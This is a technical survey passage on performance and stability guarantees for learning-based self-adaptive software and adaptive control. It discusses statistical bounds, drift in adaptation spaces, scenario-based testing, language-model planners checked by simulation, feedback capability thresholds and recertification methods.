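In the experiment, κ is 1 percentage point and 1 − α is 90%. The term 2Uκ is 200, so with the learner the bound can't be below √200 + 1, about 15 points, and the confidence can't exceed 81%. The term δ raises the bound further. The system trained on all the configurations for its first 30 cycles, which gives 122,880 examples. For η = 0.05, δ is then about 790, and the bound exceeds 32 points even if the regression fits its training data perfectly.

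The measured effect was much smaller. From cycle 31 to cycle 200, the best of the remaining configurations was on average 2.1 points worse than the best of all 4,096, and at most 10.4 points worse. These results are consistent with the theorem but barely test it, because the bound is so loose. An engineer could reasonably use the shortcut in this network based on the measurements, but the theorem alone would be a poor reason to, since it allows the network to lose 32 points more of its messages than necessary, which would make it nearly unusable.

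Some of the theorem's assumptions are also doubtful here. It treats the training examples as independent, but all 4,096 configurations in a cycle experience the same interference. Counting cycles instead gives only 30 independent examples, and the formula for δ requires more than 86. The survival estimate also assumes that prediction errors are independent, but a regression that overestimates the interference on one radio link may reject every configuration that uses that link, including all the near-best ones. The estimate also treats √r, a typical error, as the largest possible error.

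The experiment measures distance from the best available choice, not stability. A managing system that switched between two equally good configurations every cycle would get a perfect score, even if the switching caused trouble.

A learner's accuracy may also have little effect on how well the whole system works. In *Online ML Self-adaptation in Face of Traps*, Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues (2023) simulated drones that scare birds away from crops and share a charger with too few places. A neural network predicted how long each drone would have to wait to charge. It seemed useful compared with fixed predictions of 0 and 100 time steps, but when they tried other fixed values, always predicting about 35 steps worked about as well.

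In a second scenario, a forecast of the number of birds did help, reducing crop damage from 34.7% to 25.6%. The forecast used only the time of day, and the simulated birds followed the same pattern every day. Both results are averages from simulations, so they show how much the learner helps in familiar conditions but don't bound what happens when the birds change their habits.

### When the options themselves drift

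The theorem about narrowing the options also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. The 109 papers that Gheibi and colleagues reviewed in 2021 rarely discussed what happens when this assumption fails. Only 21 papers described any open challenges. Of these, one mentioned open-world changes, two mentioned sudden changes, and one mentioned guarantees on the results of learning. Two papers acknowledged that their methods couldn't handle new situations. The review points out that most of the challenges also apply to papers that don't mention them, so these counts show how little attention the problem got before 2020, not how often it occurs.

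Gheibi and Weyns (2022), in *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, tested a response to one kind of drift on a simulated DeltaIoT network with 16 sensors and 1,296 configurations. Each configuration can be plotted as a point on a graph by its estimated packet loss and energy use. The people responsible for the network group these points into classes and rank the classes. In each ten-minute cycle, the managing system checks configurations by simulation in random order and stops at the first one that falls into the top class. If it finds none, it looks for one in the next class down.

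From cycle 250 of 350, the conditions change, as they might if construction work added interference to some radio links. Most configurations now lie outside every known class. After about ten such outliers in a cycle, the program stops rejecting them and uses whichever old class fits best, even if poorly. The ranking then barely reflects how good a configuration is.

Gheibi and Weyns add a second loop, which they call lifelong self-adaptation, on top of the managing system. Every ten cycles, it checks what share of the recent results lies outside all the known classes. If the share reaches 20%, it fits new classes to those results and shows them to an operator, who can redraw them and then ranks all the classes, old and new.

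| Cycles 250 to 350 | Mean packet loss | Mean utility (0 to 1) | Shortfall in rank (0 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal classes, computed afterwards | 17.7% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Added loop, with operator | 18.0% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Added loop, no operator | 38.0% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| No added loop | 37.3% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Utility is a weighted combination of packet loss (0.8) and energy use (0.2). The shortfall compares the rank of the chosen class with the rank of the class that ideal grouping would have chosen.

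Before the drift, all four versions lost about 10% of the messages. The drift therefore raised message loss by about 7 percentage points even with ideal classes, because the network had become worse. Outdated classes added the other 20 points. The added loop eliminated almost all of those 20 points when there was an operator, but none otherwise, because a new class has no effect until someone ranks it.

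The model checker did not cause the extra losses. It used the latest measurements of interference and traffic in every cycle, so its estimates could be accurate to within their stated margin while the managing system kept choosing bad configurations. An engineer who monitored only the checker's confidence level would not have noticed the problem.

Gheibi and Weyns ran 24 scenarios that varied the preferences, the order in which classes appeared, and whether the operator was involved. The operator raised mean utility across the scenarios from 0.68 to 0.79. The gain came mainly from three of the six orders of appearance. In the other three, the old classes still led to good choices, so this kind of drift isn't always harmful.

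The operator in these tests was simulated. It ranked the new classes automatically according to the stated preferences, without errors or delays. A real operator might be unavailable or need time to consider an unfamiliar trade-off, which could leave the network running on outdated classes for much longer than the 100 minutes between checks.

Their earlier work dealt with changes in a learner's inputs, and whether people were needed depended on the case. For a DeltaIoT network with recurring noise, the added loop could retrain the learner without human help because simulation supplied the correct answers. For a gas delivery station, where a classifier identifies the gas from sensor readings that drift, someone had to run chemical tests to label some of the new data.

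The study measures average performance and how well the system satisfies its ranked goals, but not stability, and the added loop comes with no guarantee. The loop also handles only a limited kind of openness. The configurations stay the same, the new results must form roughly Gaussian clusters, and the change has to show up in packet loss or energy use. If the new interference mainly delayed messages, packet loss and energy use might stay the same, and the loop would not detect the change.

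### Random tests of the whole system

Another way to get a guarantee is to ignore the inside of the system and test it many times. In *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (2020), Mandrioli and Maggio choose random conditions for each test, run the managed and managing systems together, and record one number that shows how well the adaptation worked. The worst result so far becomes the bound. A result from scenario theory, which control theorists developed for designing robust controllers, shows how far to trust it:

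(1 − ε)ⁿ = β.

After n independent tests, with confidence 1 − β, the probability that another test of the same kind gives a worse result than any recorded so far is at most ε. For example, suppose ε is 0.02 and n is 500. One random test misses the worst 2% of all possible results with probability 0.98, so all 500 tests miss them with probability 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, which is β. If at least one test lands in the worst 2%, the worst recorded result is also in that group, so another test has at most a 2% chance of giving a worse one.

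The first example is a simulated health service that sends patients' data to outside providers, some of which fail. The managing system sends more requests to providers that have worked well. Each test randomizes the failures and the number and mix of requests, and records the average number of attempts per request. The worst average in 500 tests was 2.081, which gives 99.996% confidence that at most 2% of further tests would average more than 2.081 attempts. The worst average was the same after 250 tests, but the confidence for the same 2% was only 99.36%.

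The formula doesn't contain the number of servers, the size of the software or the type of learner, so it is very convenient for systems that nobody can model. It also needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution of results. But it requires many tests if failures must be rare. To show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most one in a million, engineers would need about 4.6 million tests with no result beyond the bound they want to guarantee.

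The bound covers worst-case performance over a test, which is more useful for safety than an average but doesn't establish stability. Mandrioli and Maggio's second example compares four ways of choosing the compression settings for a video. One lowers the quality setting by 5 whenever a frame is too large and raises it by 5 whenever a frame is too small. The setting keeps changing unless the frame size is exactly right or the setting reaches the end of its range, so it can oscillate forever even on a steady scene. The test records the average excess size over the whole video, which can be the same for an oscillation as for a steady excess.

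A bound can also hold for a managing system that has little effect. In an extended version of the work, Mandrioli and Maggio (2021) tested software that redirects simulated cars away from busy streets, running 300 tests with the adaptation and 300 without it. In the worst test with adaptation, trips took on average 3.02 times as long as on empty roads, compared with 3.06 times in the worst test without it. Each figure is a bound that holds in 97% of cases, with 99.99% confidence. The small difference between them suggests that this strategy isn't worth using.

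Engineers could apply the same theorem to a property closer to stability. *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diniz Caldas, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) used regression and a genetic algorithm to tune the controller of a prototype network of health sensors. It measured the four control properties in the network's response and reported 100% stability, with overshoot and remaining error below 3%. Here, "stability" means that the measured response settled within a chosen band during the experiments. If someone ran 500 random tests and the response settled in all of them, the theorem would give 99.996% confidence that at most 2% of similar runs would fail to settle.

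But such a result covers only runs of the tested length, so it can miss slow drift, such as that in the adaptive gain. Tests that each start with a new learner also provide little evidence about a learner that has been running for a year.

### Environments that the tests never sampled

The phrase "of the same kind" limits the guarantee more than the 2% does. Suppose that each test of the health service represents one day, and that the simulated providers fail independently of each other. In operation, on one day in ten, all the providers fail together because they share a data centre, and requests on those days always need more than 2.081 attempts. The tests limit bad results to 2% of ordinary days. Overall, the share of bad days can then be as high as

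0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%.

Another 5,000 tests with independent failures could reduce the 2%, but the share would stay at 10% or more.

The problem remains if the tests include the shared failure too rarely. If it occurs in one test in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 tests contains it. The bound still holds for the distribution the tests sample, because 0.1% is well within the permitted 2%, but it fails in operation, where the shared failure is a hundred times as common.

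In general, if no condition is more than w times as common in operation as in the tests, the 2% becomes at most w × 2%. For w = 3 that is 6%, which may be acceptable. For w = 100 the limit is 200%, which means nothing. A completely new condition has probability zero in the tests, so no value of w covers it. Someone therefore has to justify a limit on w. (Other methods adjust a threshold as errors occur, to control the long-run error rate under shift.)

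Mandrioli and Maggio divided their 160 test videos by resolution and considered a company that tests its compression software on 360p, 480p, 720p and 2160p video, then buys 1080p cameras. The bound from the original tests can fail even though 1080p lies between two tested resolutions. For the strategy that learns by trying out settings, the worst average excess rose from 25,153 bytes per frame in the tested resolutions to 35,190 with 1080p video, an increase of 40%. For a strategy that chooses settings with a mathematical model, the new resolution would have raised the worst excess by less than 2%. The company could not tell from its original tests which strategy has this problem.

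Mandrioli and Maggio acknowledge that people build self-adaptive software because they don't know all the conditions it will meet, yet random testing requires them to describe those conditions well enough to sample them. They suggest using records from the running system where available. These records can include past failures that no engineer thought of, but they don't help with new conditions, such as the data centre that the providers will start sharing next month.

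### Language models that plan the adaptation

The language models that Li and colleagues survey can write an adaptation plan directly. The bound on narrowing the options doesn't carry over to them because its error term grows with the learner's flexibility. That term was already too large to be useful for a regression with a VC dimension of 86. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, and a language model can have billions.

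Statistical model checking still works, because the simulation runs the same way whether a regression, a language model or a person proposed the configuration. A managing system can let the language model suggest a few configurations and reject any that fail the check. Each accepted configuration then has a guarantee under the runtime model, although the language model may have failed to suggest much better ones.

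But a language model can also propose something outside the list of configurations, such as moving a sensor or asking a neighbour to change the channel of a competing network. In an open world, that could be its greatest advantage over a regression that only ranks 4,096 known options. However, the runtime model may be unable to simulate the proposal, so engineers would have to extend the model first or accept the plan without a check.

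The scenario theorem applies too, because it treats the managing system as a closed box. The bound holds only for the tested version of the language model, with the same prompt and tools. If the supplier replaces the model, the engineers need another 500 tests for the same guarantee. If the model keeps notes from earlier decisions, tests that start without notes don't represent the system after months of use.

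The definition of a single test also matters. If each test is one decision and the language model makes a decision every ten minutes, a 2% limit allows almost three bad decisions a day. The model might rent too many servers in one decision, then correct the error in the next or make it worse by releasing too many. Either outcome could meet the 2% limit, so engineers would have to test whole sequences of decisions to learn whether the system recovers.

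## How much uncertainty any feedback can handle

Every guarantee so far has needed someone to supply a limit, such as a range for the growth rate. Control theorists have proved that, for some kinds of plant, no learner can do without such a limit by working out what it needs from the running system. For these plants, every controller fails in at least one environment, however it uses its observations and however much computing power it has.

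### The threshold of Xie and Guo

In 2000, Xie and Guo studied the plant

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where y is a single number, u is the correction, w is a disturbance of limited size, and nobody knows f. For the website, f(y) was a·y, so only the number a was uncertain. Here f can be any curve. The controller may use everything it has observed so far, in any way it likes, and only has to keep y bounded.

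Xie and Guo measured the uncertainty by how steep f can be over long distances. The curve has slope at most L if, for every number L′ above L, there is a constant c such that

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L′·|x − z| + c for all x and z.

The constant allows for jumps and small-scale roughness. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, a survey of this research, states the result in two parts:

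- If L is below 3/2 + √2, which is about 2.91, one controller keeps y bounded for every f with slope at most L.
- If L is 3/2 + √2 or more, then for every controller and every starting state there is such an f for which y is unbounded.

Without control, y stays bounded whenever L is below 1, because large deviations shrink by themselves. Learning therefore raises the limit on the slope L from 1 to 2.91, and no feedback can raise it further.

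The slope L only has to describe the part of f that the engineer doesn't know. With a model f₀, the controller can cancel f₀(y) and treat the model's error, f − f₀, as the unknown curve. Using a learned model as f₀ can help a lot. The constant c covers errors of limited size, so L depends on how the error grows far from the training data, where a learned model is least reliable.

### The proof as a game

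An imaginary opponent makes up f during the run. At each step, the controller chooses u, and then the opponent chooses the value of f at the current state, keeping the slope between this value and every earlier one within the limit. Values chosen this way always fit a single curve, so the same run could have happened with a plant whose f never changed.

Xie and Guo's controller finds the visited state nearest to the current one, uses the same value of f for both, and aims for the middle of the range of states visited so far. If the nearest visited state is at distance d, the error in f is at most L·d (leaving out w and c), so the next state lands within L·d of the middle. When the current state is at the edge of the range, no controller can guarantee a smaller distance for the next step, because the opponent can choose the value of f from an interval of length 2·L·d. Whatever the controller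 does, one end of that interval puts the next state at least L·d from the middle.

Let h be half the width of the range. If the opponent pushes the next state as far out as possible, it lands outside the range by L·d − h. That distance is the new d, and the range becomes wider by the same amount. Putting the two steps together gives

d(t+2) = (L + ½)·d(t+1) − L·d(t).

For L above 1, this sequence can keep growing only if z² − (L + ½)·z + L = 0 has real solutions, which requires L ≥ 3/2 + √2. For smaller L, the sequence eventually turns negative, so the next state falls inside the range.

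Suppose the first two states are 0 and 1. With L = 2.5, the range of visited states grows by 2, 3.5, 5.5, 7.75, 9.5, 9.1 and 3.6, then stops at a width of 42. By then the largest gap between neighbouring visited states is 9.5, so any state inside the range is within 4.75 of a visited one. The next state therefore lands within 11.9 of the middle, which is inside the range because the range extends 21 to each side. With L = 3, the range grows by 2.5, 5.75, 12.6 and 26.9, and keeps growing at a rate that approaches doubling every step.

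A bounded state can still be very large. The same opponent stretches the range to a width of 5.6 when L is 2, but to about 900 billion when L is 2.9. Any real website would fail long before that, so 2.91 is not a safe design value.

At L = 3, this controller can fail even on a very simple curve. With f(y) = 3y, the states are 0, 1, 3.5, 9.25 and 21.9, as in the game. A controller designed for straight lines would identify the slope almost at once and cancel it, but it would fail on some other curve with bends in the wrong places. Every controller fails on some curve, but no single curve makes them all fail, because u = −f(y) works for any f that the engineer knows.

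### More dimensions

Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, extends the theorem to plants with d state variables. Each variable has its own correction, and the unknown f may link all of them. Liu proves that there is an exact threshold in every dimension. It is 2.91 for one variable and never rises as variables are added. For two variables it is at least 1.4, for 100 it is below 1.141, and for 1,000 it is below 1.01975. For large d it is approximately

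1 + ln(d)/(2d),

so it tends to 1. Since a system with no control at all tolerates any slope below 1, even the best possible learner gains less than 2% in 1,000 dimensions.

In one dimension, the visited states soon surround the current one, but in many dimensions the opponent can keep pushing the state in new directions where the controller has no nearby observations. In Liu's construction for 1,000 variables, each push is perpendicular to the last 499 states and responses, and the pushes grow by at least 1.78% per step. By the time the opponent has to reuse a direction, the pushes are more than 6,600 times larger. The old observations in that direction all come from states that are now relatively close to the centre, so the controller can learn little from them about f further out.

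Part of the proof uses Martin's theorem that one side must have a winning strategy in games of this kind. Liu shows that the same side wins whatever has happened so far, so lucky early observations can't change the threshold. At or above the threshold, the controller fails from every starting state, even with no disturbance.

Below the threshold, a single controller works even when L and the size of the disturbance are unknown. It starts with assumed values for both and switches to larger values whenever the observations contradict them. However, Martin's theorem proves only that the strategies this controller needs exist, and gives no practical way to compute them. Liu also gives an explicit nearest-neighbour controller, which is guaranteed to work up to a slope of 1.4 with two variables and about 1.16 with three.

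Known structure can prevent this loss. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) considers a network whose nodes all have the same unknown one-variable function f, and where engineers know how strongly each node affects the others. The threshold is 2.91 divided by the largest total strength of the links into any node. If three links of strength 1 lead into each node, the threshold is about 0.97. Adding nodes doesn't lower the threshold as long as the largest total stays the same, partly because every node provides data about the same f. This total plays much the same role as a row sum in the small-gain theorem.

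### Growth, slow sampling and hidden switching

Guo's survey describes three other limits. In the first, the engineer knows the shape of the curve but not its size:

y(t+1) = θ·f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

The function f grows like y^b, θ is one unknown number and w is Gaussian noise. A standard least-squares learner stabilises the plant if b is below 4, but if b is 4 or more, y has a positive probability of growing faster than exponentially under every controller.

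The number 4 comes from a race between learning and amplification. An observation at state y(t−1) determines θ with an error of about w/y(t−1)^b. The plant multiplies this error by y(t)^b at the next step, so for noise of size 1,

y(t+1) ≈ (y(t)/y(t−1))^b.

Suppose a disturbance raises the state from 10 to 100. With b = 3, the next values are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1, so the learner has brought the state back down. With b = 5, they are 10⁵, 10¹⁵ and 10⁵⁰. The exponents follow e(t+1) = b·(e(t) − e(t−1)), and they can grow forever only if z² − b·z + b = 0 has real solutions, which requires b ≥ 4.

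Guo points out that the estimate of θ converges to the true value even while the system's state grows without bound. An engineer who monitored only the learner's accuracy would see it improve at every step. Without noise, one observation would determine θ exactly and the problem would disappear.

If the engineer also doesn't know how strongly the correction acts, the critical exponent falls from 4 to 3. Li and Guo found this earlier for bounded disturbances. *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, 2026) proves an exact condition for Gaussian noise and any number of unknown terms.

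*Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026) shows that when the exponent b is uncertain, its critical value stays at 4 if b comes from a known finite list, but falls to 3√3/2, about 2.6, if b may lie anywhere in an interval, however short. For example, if θ lies in a known interval, one controller can stabilise every case when b is either 3 or 3.001, but none can when b may be any number between 3 and 3.001. In an interval, there are always values of b too close to the true one for the controller to rule out in time.

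These results apply to controllers that act in discrete steps, as self-adaptive software does. In continuous time, controllers can stabilise some classes of plant with faster-than-linear growth. Guo's second limit concerns the time between steps. Suppose the plant is ẋ = f(x) + u, with |f(x)| ≤ L·|x| + c, and the controller measures x every h seconds and holds its correction constant in between. A controller can stabilise the plant if L·h is below ln 4, about 1.39, but none can if it is above 7.53. The survey leaves the range in between open. For an excess load that can grow at 10% per second, measuring every 13 seconds is enough, but measuring every 76 seconds is too slow for any controller.

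The third limit concerns a plant that switches at random between two modes without revealing which one is active. Suppose the website's growth factor a is 0.5 in normal conditions and 3.5 during a rush, and at each step the mode changes with probability p. When the excess is large, the last step reveals which mode was active then, but not which comes next. The best correction cancels the average of the two possibilities. If the mode stays the same, the error in a is 3p, and if it changes, the error is 3(1 − p). The average squared error is

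(1 − p)·(3p)² + p·(3(1 − p))² = 9·p·(1 − p).

Each step multiplies the mean square of the excess by this number, so it stays bounded only if p(1 − p) is below 1/9, which requires p to be below about 0.127 or above about 0.873. The controller can handle very frequent switching because it is predictable. If the two values of a differed by less than 2, the controller could handle any p, because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4.

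The result depends on the definition of stability. At p = 0.2, the mean square of the excess grows by 44% per step, because a few runs contain many mode changes close together, which make the excess enormous. But with the correction, each step multiplies the excess by 0.6 four times out of five on average and by 2.4 otherwise, so in a typical run it shrinks by about a fifth per step. Because the extreme runs are rare, an engineer who tested only a handful of runs would probably see a stable site.

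### Stabilisers that need no range

The simple adaptive law, with its ever-rising gain, stabilised the website for every a. This doesn't contradict the threshold of 2.91, because that law relies on f being a straight line through zero, so one observation determines f everywhere else. If f could be any curve, an observation would give information mainly about nearby states.

Other universal controllers need even less information. The simple law has to know whether a positive correction pushes the state up or down. Morse conjectured that no smooth controller could do without this knowledge, and Nussbaum showed in the 1980s that the conjecture is false, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts. For the plant ẋ = a·x + b·u, with a unknown and b of unknown sign, *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) gives the controller

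u = N(k)·x, k̇ = x², with N(k) = k·sin √k.

As k rises, N swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, so the controller tries both directions with growing force. The rate of change of x²/2 is (a + b·N(k))·x², and x² is the rate of change of k. Therefore

x²/2 = x(0)²/2 + a·(k − k(0)) + b·∫N dk.

If k grew forever, the swings in the integral would eventually make the right side negative, which is impossible for a square. So k stays bounded, and x goes to zero. With a = b = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0, the controller starts in the wrong direction, and x reaches 8.4 before it falls. With b = −1, the controller starts in the right direction, and x peaks at only 1.5.

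*Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Mårtensson, 1985) went much further. Its method works for any linear plant if the engineer knows how many internal variables some stabilising linear controller needs. The method sweeps through the possible controllers of that size, coming arbitrarily close to each, and slows down as the squares of the outputs and corrections add up. Eventually it spends long enough near a stabilising controller for the signals to die out, and the search stops. If the number of variables is unknown, the method can search over that number as well.

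Mårtensson calls the method "absolutely useless for every practical purpose" and values it only as a proof that such a controller exists. The search can pass through many terrible controllers before it reaches a good one. A persistent disturbance would also keep the total growing, which would push the search past every good controller it finds, much as it made the gain drift in the simple law.

If a set of linear plants is bounded and includes its boundary, and each plant in it is stabilisable, a finite list of gains can replace the endless sweep. *Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback* (Shakouri, Heidema and van Waarde, 2026) covers the set with finitely many pieces, each with its own gain and Lyapunov function. The controller uses one gain as long as the Lyapunov function falls as it should for a plant in that piece. If it doesn't, the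 real plant isn't in that piece, and the controller moves to the next one.

For example, suppose the plant is either x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) or x(t+1) = 2x(t) − u(t). The controller first applies u = −2x. In the first plant, the state goes to zero in one step. In the second, it becomes 4 times as large, so the controller switches to u = 2x and the state reaches zero one step later. The theorem guarantees exponential convergence for every plant in the set, but it assumes there are no disturbances.

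The list can be finite because a gain that works for one linear plant also works for similar ones. This argument doesn't extend to arbitrary curves. A controller that cancels one curve is sure to work for another only if the difference between them has slope below 1, and no finite list includes a curve that close to every curve of slope 3.

### Choosing among candidate controllers

Unfalsified control makes an assumption about the controllers instead of the plant. In *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, by Wang, Paul and colleagues, the engineer supplies a finite list of candidate controllers and assumes only that at least one of them stabilises the plant. The plant may be nonlinear and its structure completely unknown.

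The method can use data from one controller to test another. Suppose each candidate applies the correction u = k·(r − x), where r is the target. At x = 2, a controller with k = 1 and a target of 0 applies −2. A controller with k = 0.5 would apply the same correction if its target were −2. The observed behaviour therefore shows how the second controller would have responded to that hypothetical target.

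For each candidate, the program divides the size of the signals by the size of the hypothetical target. The candidate's score is the largest ratio so far. When the active controller's score exceeds the lowest score by more than a fixed margin, the program switches to the candidate with the lowest score. Scores never fall and at least one stays bounded, so the switching eventually stops. Wang and colleagues prove that the final loop is stable if calculating the hypothetical target is a stable operation. For simplicity, they leave out noise and disturbances and assume that the system starts at rest.

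This method can deal with structure that nobody modelled. For example, a gain of 1 fails at a = 1 if corrections reach the website two steps late, but a gain of 0.5 still works. If the candidate gains are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the assumption therefore holds, and the method can stabilise the site without a model of the delay. If the candidates are 0.8, 1 and 1.2, none of them works and there is no guarantee of stability.

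*Online Switching Control with Stability and Regret Guarantees* (Li, Preiss and colleagues, 2023) notes that the literature calls a problem feasible when at least one candidate controller works. Feasibility is a much weaker assumption than a full plant model, but it still needs justification. Data can show that a candidate has failed, but they can't show in advance that the list contains a good one. If the plant changes, the assumption has to keep holding. For changing linear plants, *Model-free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants* (Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues) requires that a suitable candidate exist at every moment and that the changes be either infrequent or slow.

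### How far the limits apply to real systems

The threshold theorem does not give the probability of failure. The bad curve depends on the controller, and there is no particular reason to expect it in a real environment unless competitors or attackers react to the system. A learner trained on thousands of similar websites might do very well on most new ones, even if some have slopes above 2.91, but its guarantee would be only statistical.

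The argument that bad cases are rare is weaker against some of the other limits. With growth of order 4 or more, failure has positive probability even without an opponent, when both θ and the noise are random. That probability may still be small, and Guo's theorem doesn't give its size. In the hidden-switching example, random mode changes alone make the mean square grow.

Liu's model is also special because the controller can correct every state variable directly, whereas the website has two settings and many more internal variables. Allowing all these corrections makes the impossibility result stronger. If a controller that can correct every variable can't stabilise a class of plants, one with fewer corrections can't either, because the first could do the same thing by leaving its extra corrections at zero. Guo gives a related limit for a plant with one correction, in which f depends on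 the last p outputs. With the slope measured against the sum of the changes in those outputs, every controller fails for some f at slopes of about 1.80 or more for p = 2, and 1.41 or more for p = 3. This limit falls towards 0.5 as p increases.

The model's more doubtful assumption is that every variable may affect every other in an unknown way. Engineers often know that most variables don't affect each other, or that several parts follow the same rule. This knowledge can help far more than a better learning algorithm. For example, the threshold for the network of identical nodes doesn't fall as the number of nodes rises.

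Many systems also need only local stability. If growth is of order 5 and θ is between −10 and 10, the term θ·y⁵ is at most about 0.31 in size while y is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the disturbances never exceed 0.18 in size, a state that starts in that interval stays there without any control. In Liu's proof for unknown exponents, the failures likewise start from large states. Gaussian noise is unbounded, however, so it will eventually push the state out of any such interval.

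Starting close to the resting point doesn't remove the slope threshold, because the controller can fail from any starting state. The curve f that makes it fail can have sharp corners at every scale. If the engineer knows that f is smooth, however, it is nearly a straight line close to the resting point, and the methods for linear plants can work there. The size of that region depends on how sharply f can bend, and the engineer also needs a limit on the disturbances to show that the system stays inside it.

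## Renewing a guarantee while the system runs

Engineers can't include every environment in a proof, and for some kinds of plant no feedback could keep the system stable in all of them. They can instead plan to replace the guarantee when the environment changes, but they then have to show that the new one will be ready before the system reaches a state from which it can't recover.

### Five steps and a deadline

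For the website with a gain of 1, the proof covers growth factors a between 0.5 and 1.5. If a jumps to 2.3, the excess load grows by 30% per step. An excess that starts at 1 then reaches 8.2 at step 8 and 10.6 at step 9. If the model behind the proof describes the site only up to an excess of 10, the system has eight steps to do five things.

**Detecting the change.** Under the old certificate, the excess should at least halve at each step. If nothing else disturbs the site, a rise from 1 to 1.3 proves after one step that a has left its range. But if the certificate allows for outside disturbances of up to 3, an excess of 1 could rise to 3.5 even with a = 1.5, so after a rise to 1.3, a could still be in its range. Permitted disturbances can't explain the growth once 1.3·x is more than 0.5·x + 3, which means an excess x above 3.75. The excess first passes that level at step 6, so the reading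 at step 7 is the first to prove that a has left its range. No test could prove this sooner, because a = 1.5 with permitted disturbances could have produced the same readings up to step 6.

A backup controller can keep the system within bounds for longer even if it doesn't stabilise the plant. If the site raises its gain to 1.2 at step 2, when the growth is merely suspicious, the excess grows by only 10% per step and passes 10 at step 21 instead of step 9. However, the backup has to suit the change. If the change had been a delay in corrections, a higher gain would have made the oscillation worse.

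Data from steps 6 and 7 can be used to update the model. Without the backup, the excess rises from 4.83 at step 6 to 6.27 at step 7, after a correction of −4.83. The disturbance is at most 3 in either direction, so a must lie between 1.68 and 2.92.

To recertify the system, we check a gain of 2.3 against every a in that interval. The gain differs from each a by at most about 0.62, so each new excess is at most 0.62 times the old one plus 3. An excess below 10 therefore stays below 10, and in the long run it is at most about 7.9.

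The correction at step 8 is the last one that can keep the excess below 10, so the system has one step to spare, or none if the site's servers limit each correction to 10. A correction of that size at step 7 brings the excess down to 4.4, but at step 8 it would leave the excess at 8.8, higher than before.

Recertifying took one line of arithmetic here, but verifying a neural controller took between 49 seconds and several hours in the drone tests described earlier. Eight steps last 80 seconds if the loop runs every ten seconds, but only 0.08 seconds on a drone that updates its controls 100 times a second. Researchers therefore mostly prepare for changes in advance or accept a weaker guarantee during a change.

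### Enlarging a certified region from data

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, showed how a system can update its model and recertify itself when the plant is unknown but doesn't change. They start with a rough model, a Lyapunov function V and a controller that stabilises the plant in a small region. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ at every point, learns the error of the rough model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is within β·σ of the prediction for all states and actions at once. If L is the steepest slope of V, then

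V(next state) ≤ V(μ) + L·β·σ.

The program checks on a fine grid of states that this upper bound is below the current value of V by a margin that covers the gaps between grid points. The largest level set of V in which every grid point passes this check is a region of attraction, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

Among the actions that will surely lead back into the region, the program then chooses the one whose predicted outcome is most uncertain. It tries that action, adds the result to the data and repeats the check. As σ shrinks, more states pass and the region grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with the same probability, the system never leaves the true region of attraction while it explores. After finitely many measurements, it has also explored at least as much as an ideal learner given the next value of V to within a chosen accuracy.

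The growth of the region depends on smoothness. Suppose the engineer measures that an excess of 2 becomes 1, and knows that the next excess changes at most three times as fast as the current one. An excess of 2 + s then becomes at most 1 + 3s, which is a decrease as long as s is below 0.5, so the one measurement at 2 proves a decrease for excesses from 2 up to 2.5. If the limit is ten times instead of three, the range ends at about 2.11. Without any limit, the measurement proves a decrease only at 2 itself.

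This assumption rules out jumps, such as a database that slows down abruptly when its memory is full, or a robot's foot that loses contact with the ground. The engineer also has to supply the limit. Measurements can show that it is too low, but no finite number of measurements can show that it is high enough. The exploration proof also needs a known bound on how complicated the model's error can be, and this bound determines β.

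Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The initial model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. To learn from so little data, they fixed β at 2 instead of using the larger theoretical value. The confidence level then applies to each state separately, but a Lyapunov proof requires the decrease to hold at every state in the region at once.

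The method enlarges the set of certified states but assumes that the environment stays the same. At every update, it intersects the new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, which is valid only if old measurements still describe the plant. After a sudden change, those intervals could certify states from which the system now diverges. The initial controller might also not stabilise the changed plant anywhere, leaving no safe region to start from.

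### Methods for sudden changes

*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) lets a robot's model give less weight to old data, which slow learning after the robot's dynamics change. At each step, the program calculates how well the latest measurement fits two hypotheses, that the dynamics have continued as before or that they have just changed. Under the second hypothesis, it gives earlier data less weight. Because one odd reading may be noise, the program keeps several possible histories of when the dynamics changed and weights their predictions. It updates only the model's last layer during operation, and because that layer is linear, each update is a short calculation.

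In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, Yadav and colleagues pushed the cart and made the cart and pole 10% lighter during the run. Their method's cumulative prediction error was 5.83, compared with 10.28 without the change detector and 24.03 without any learning during the run. On recorded quadrotor flights with loads that weren't in the training data, its error was only 1% lower than the best competing method's. They also flew a quadrotor that dropped a swinging load mid-flight.

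Their theorem compares the model's squared error with that of the best sequence of models chosen in hindsight, when the dynamics change κ times in T steps. The total extra error grows at most in proportion to log T and to κ, but most of it could fall in the few steps after each change, when the controller has the least time to respond. The theorem therefore shows that the model eventually learns the new dynamics, but it doesn't establish stability before or after that.

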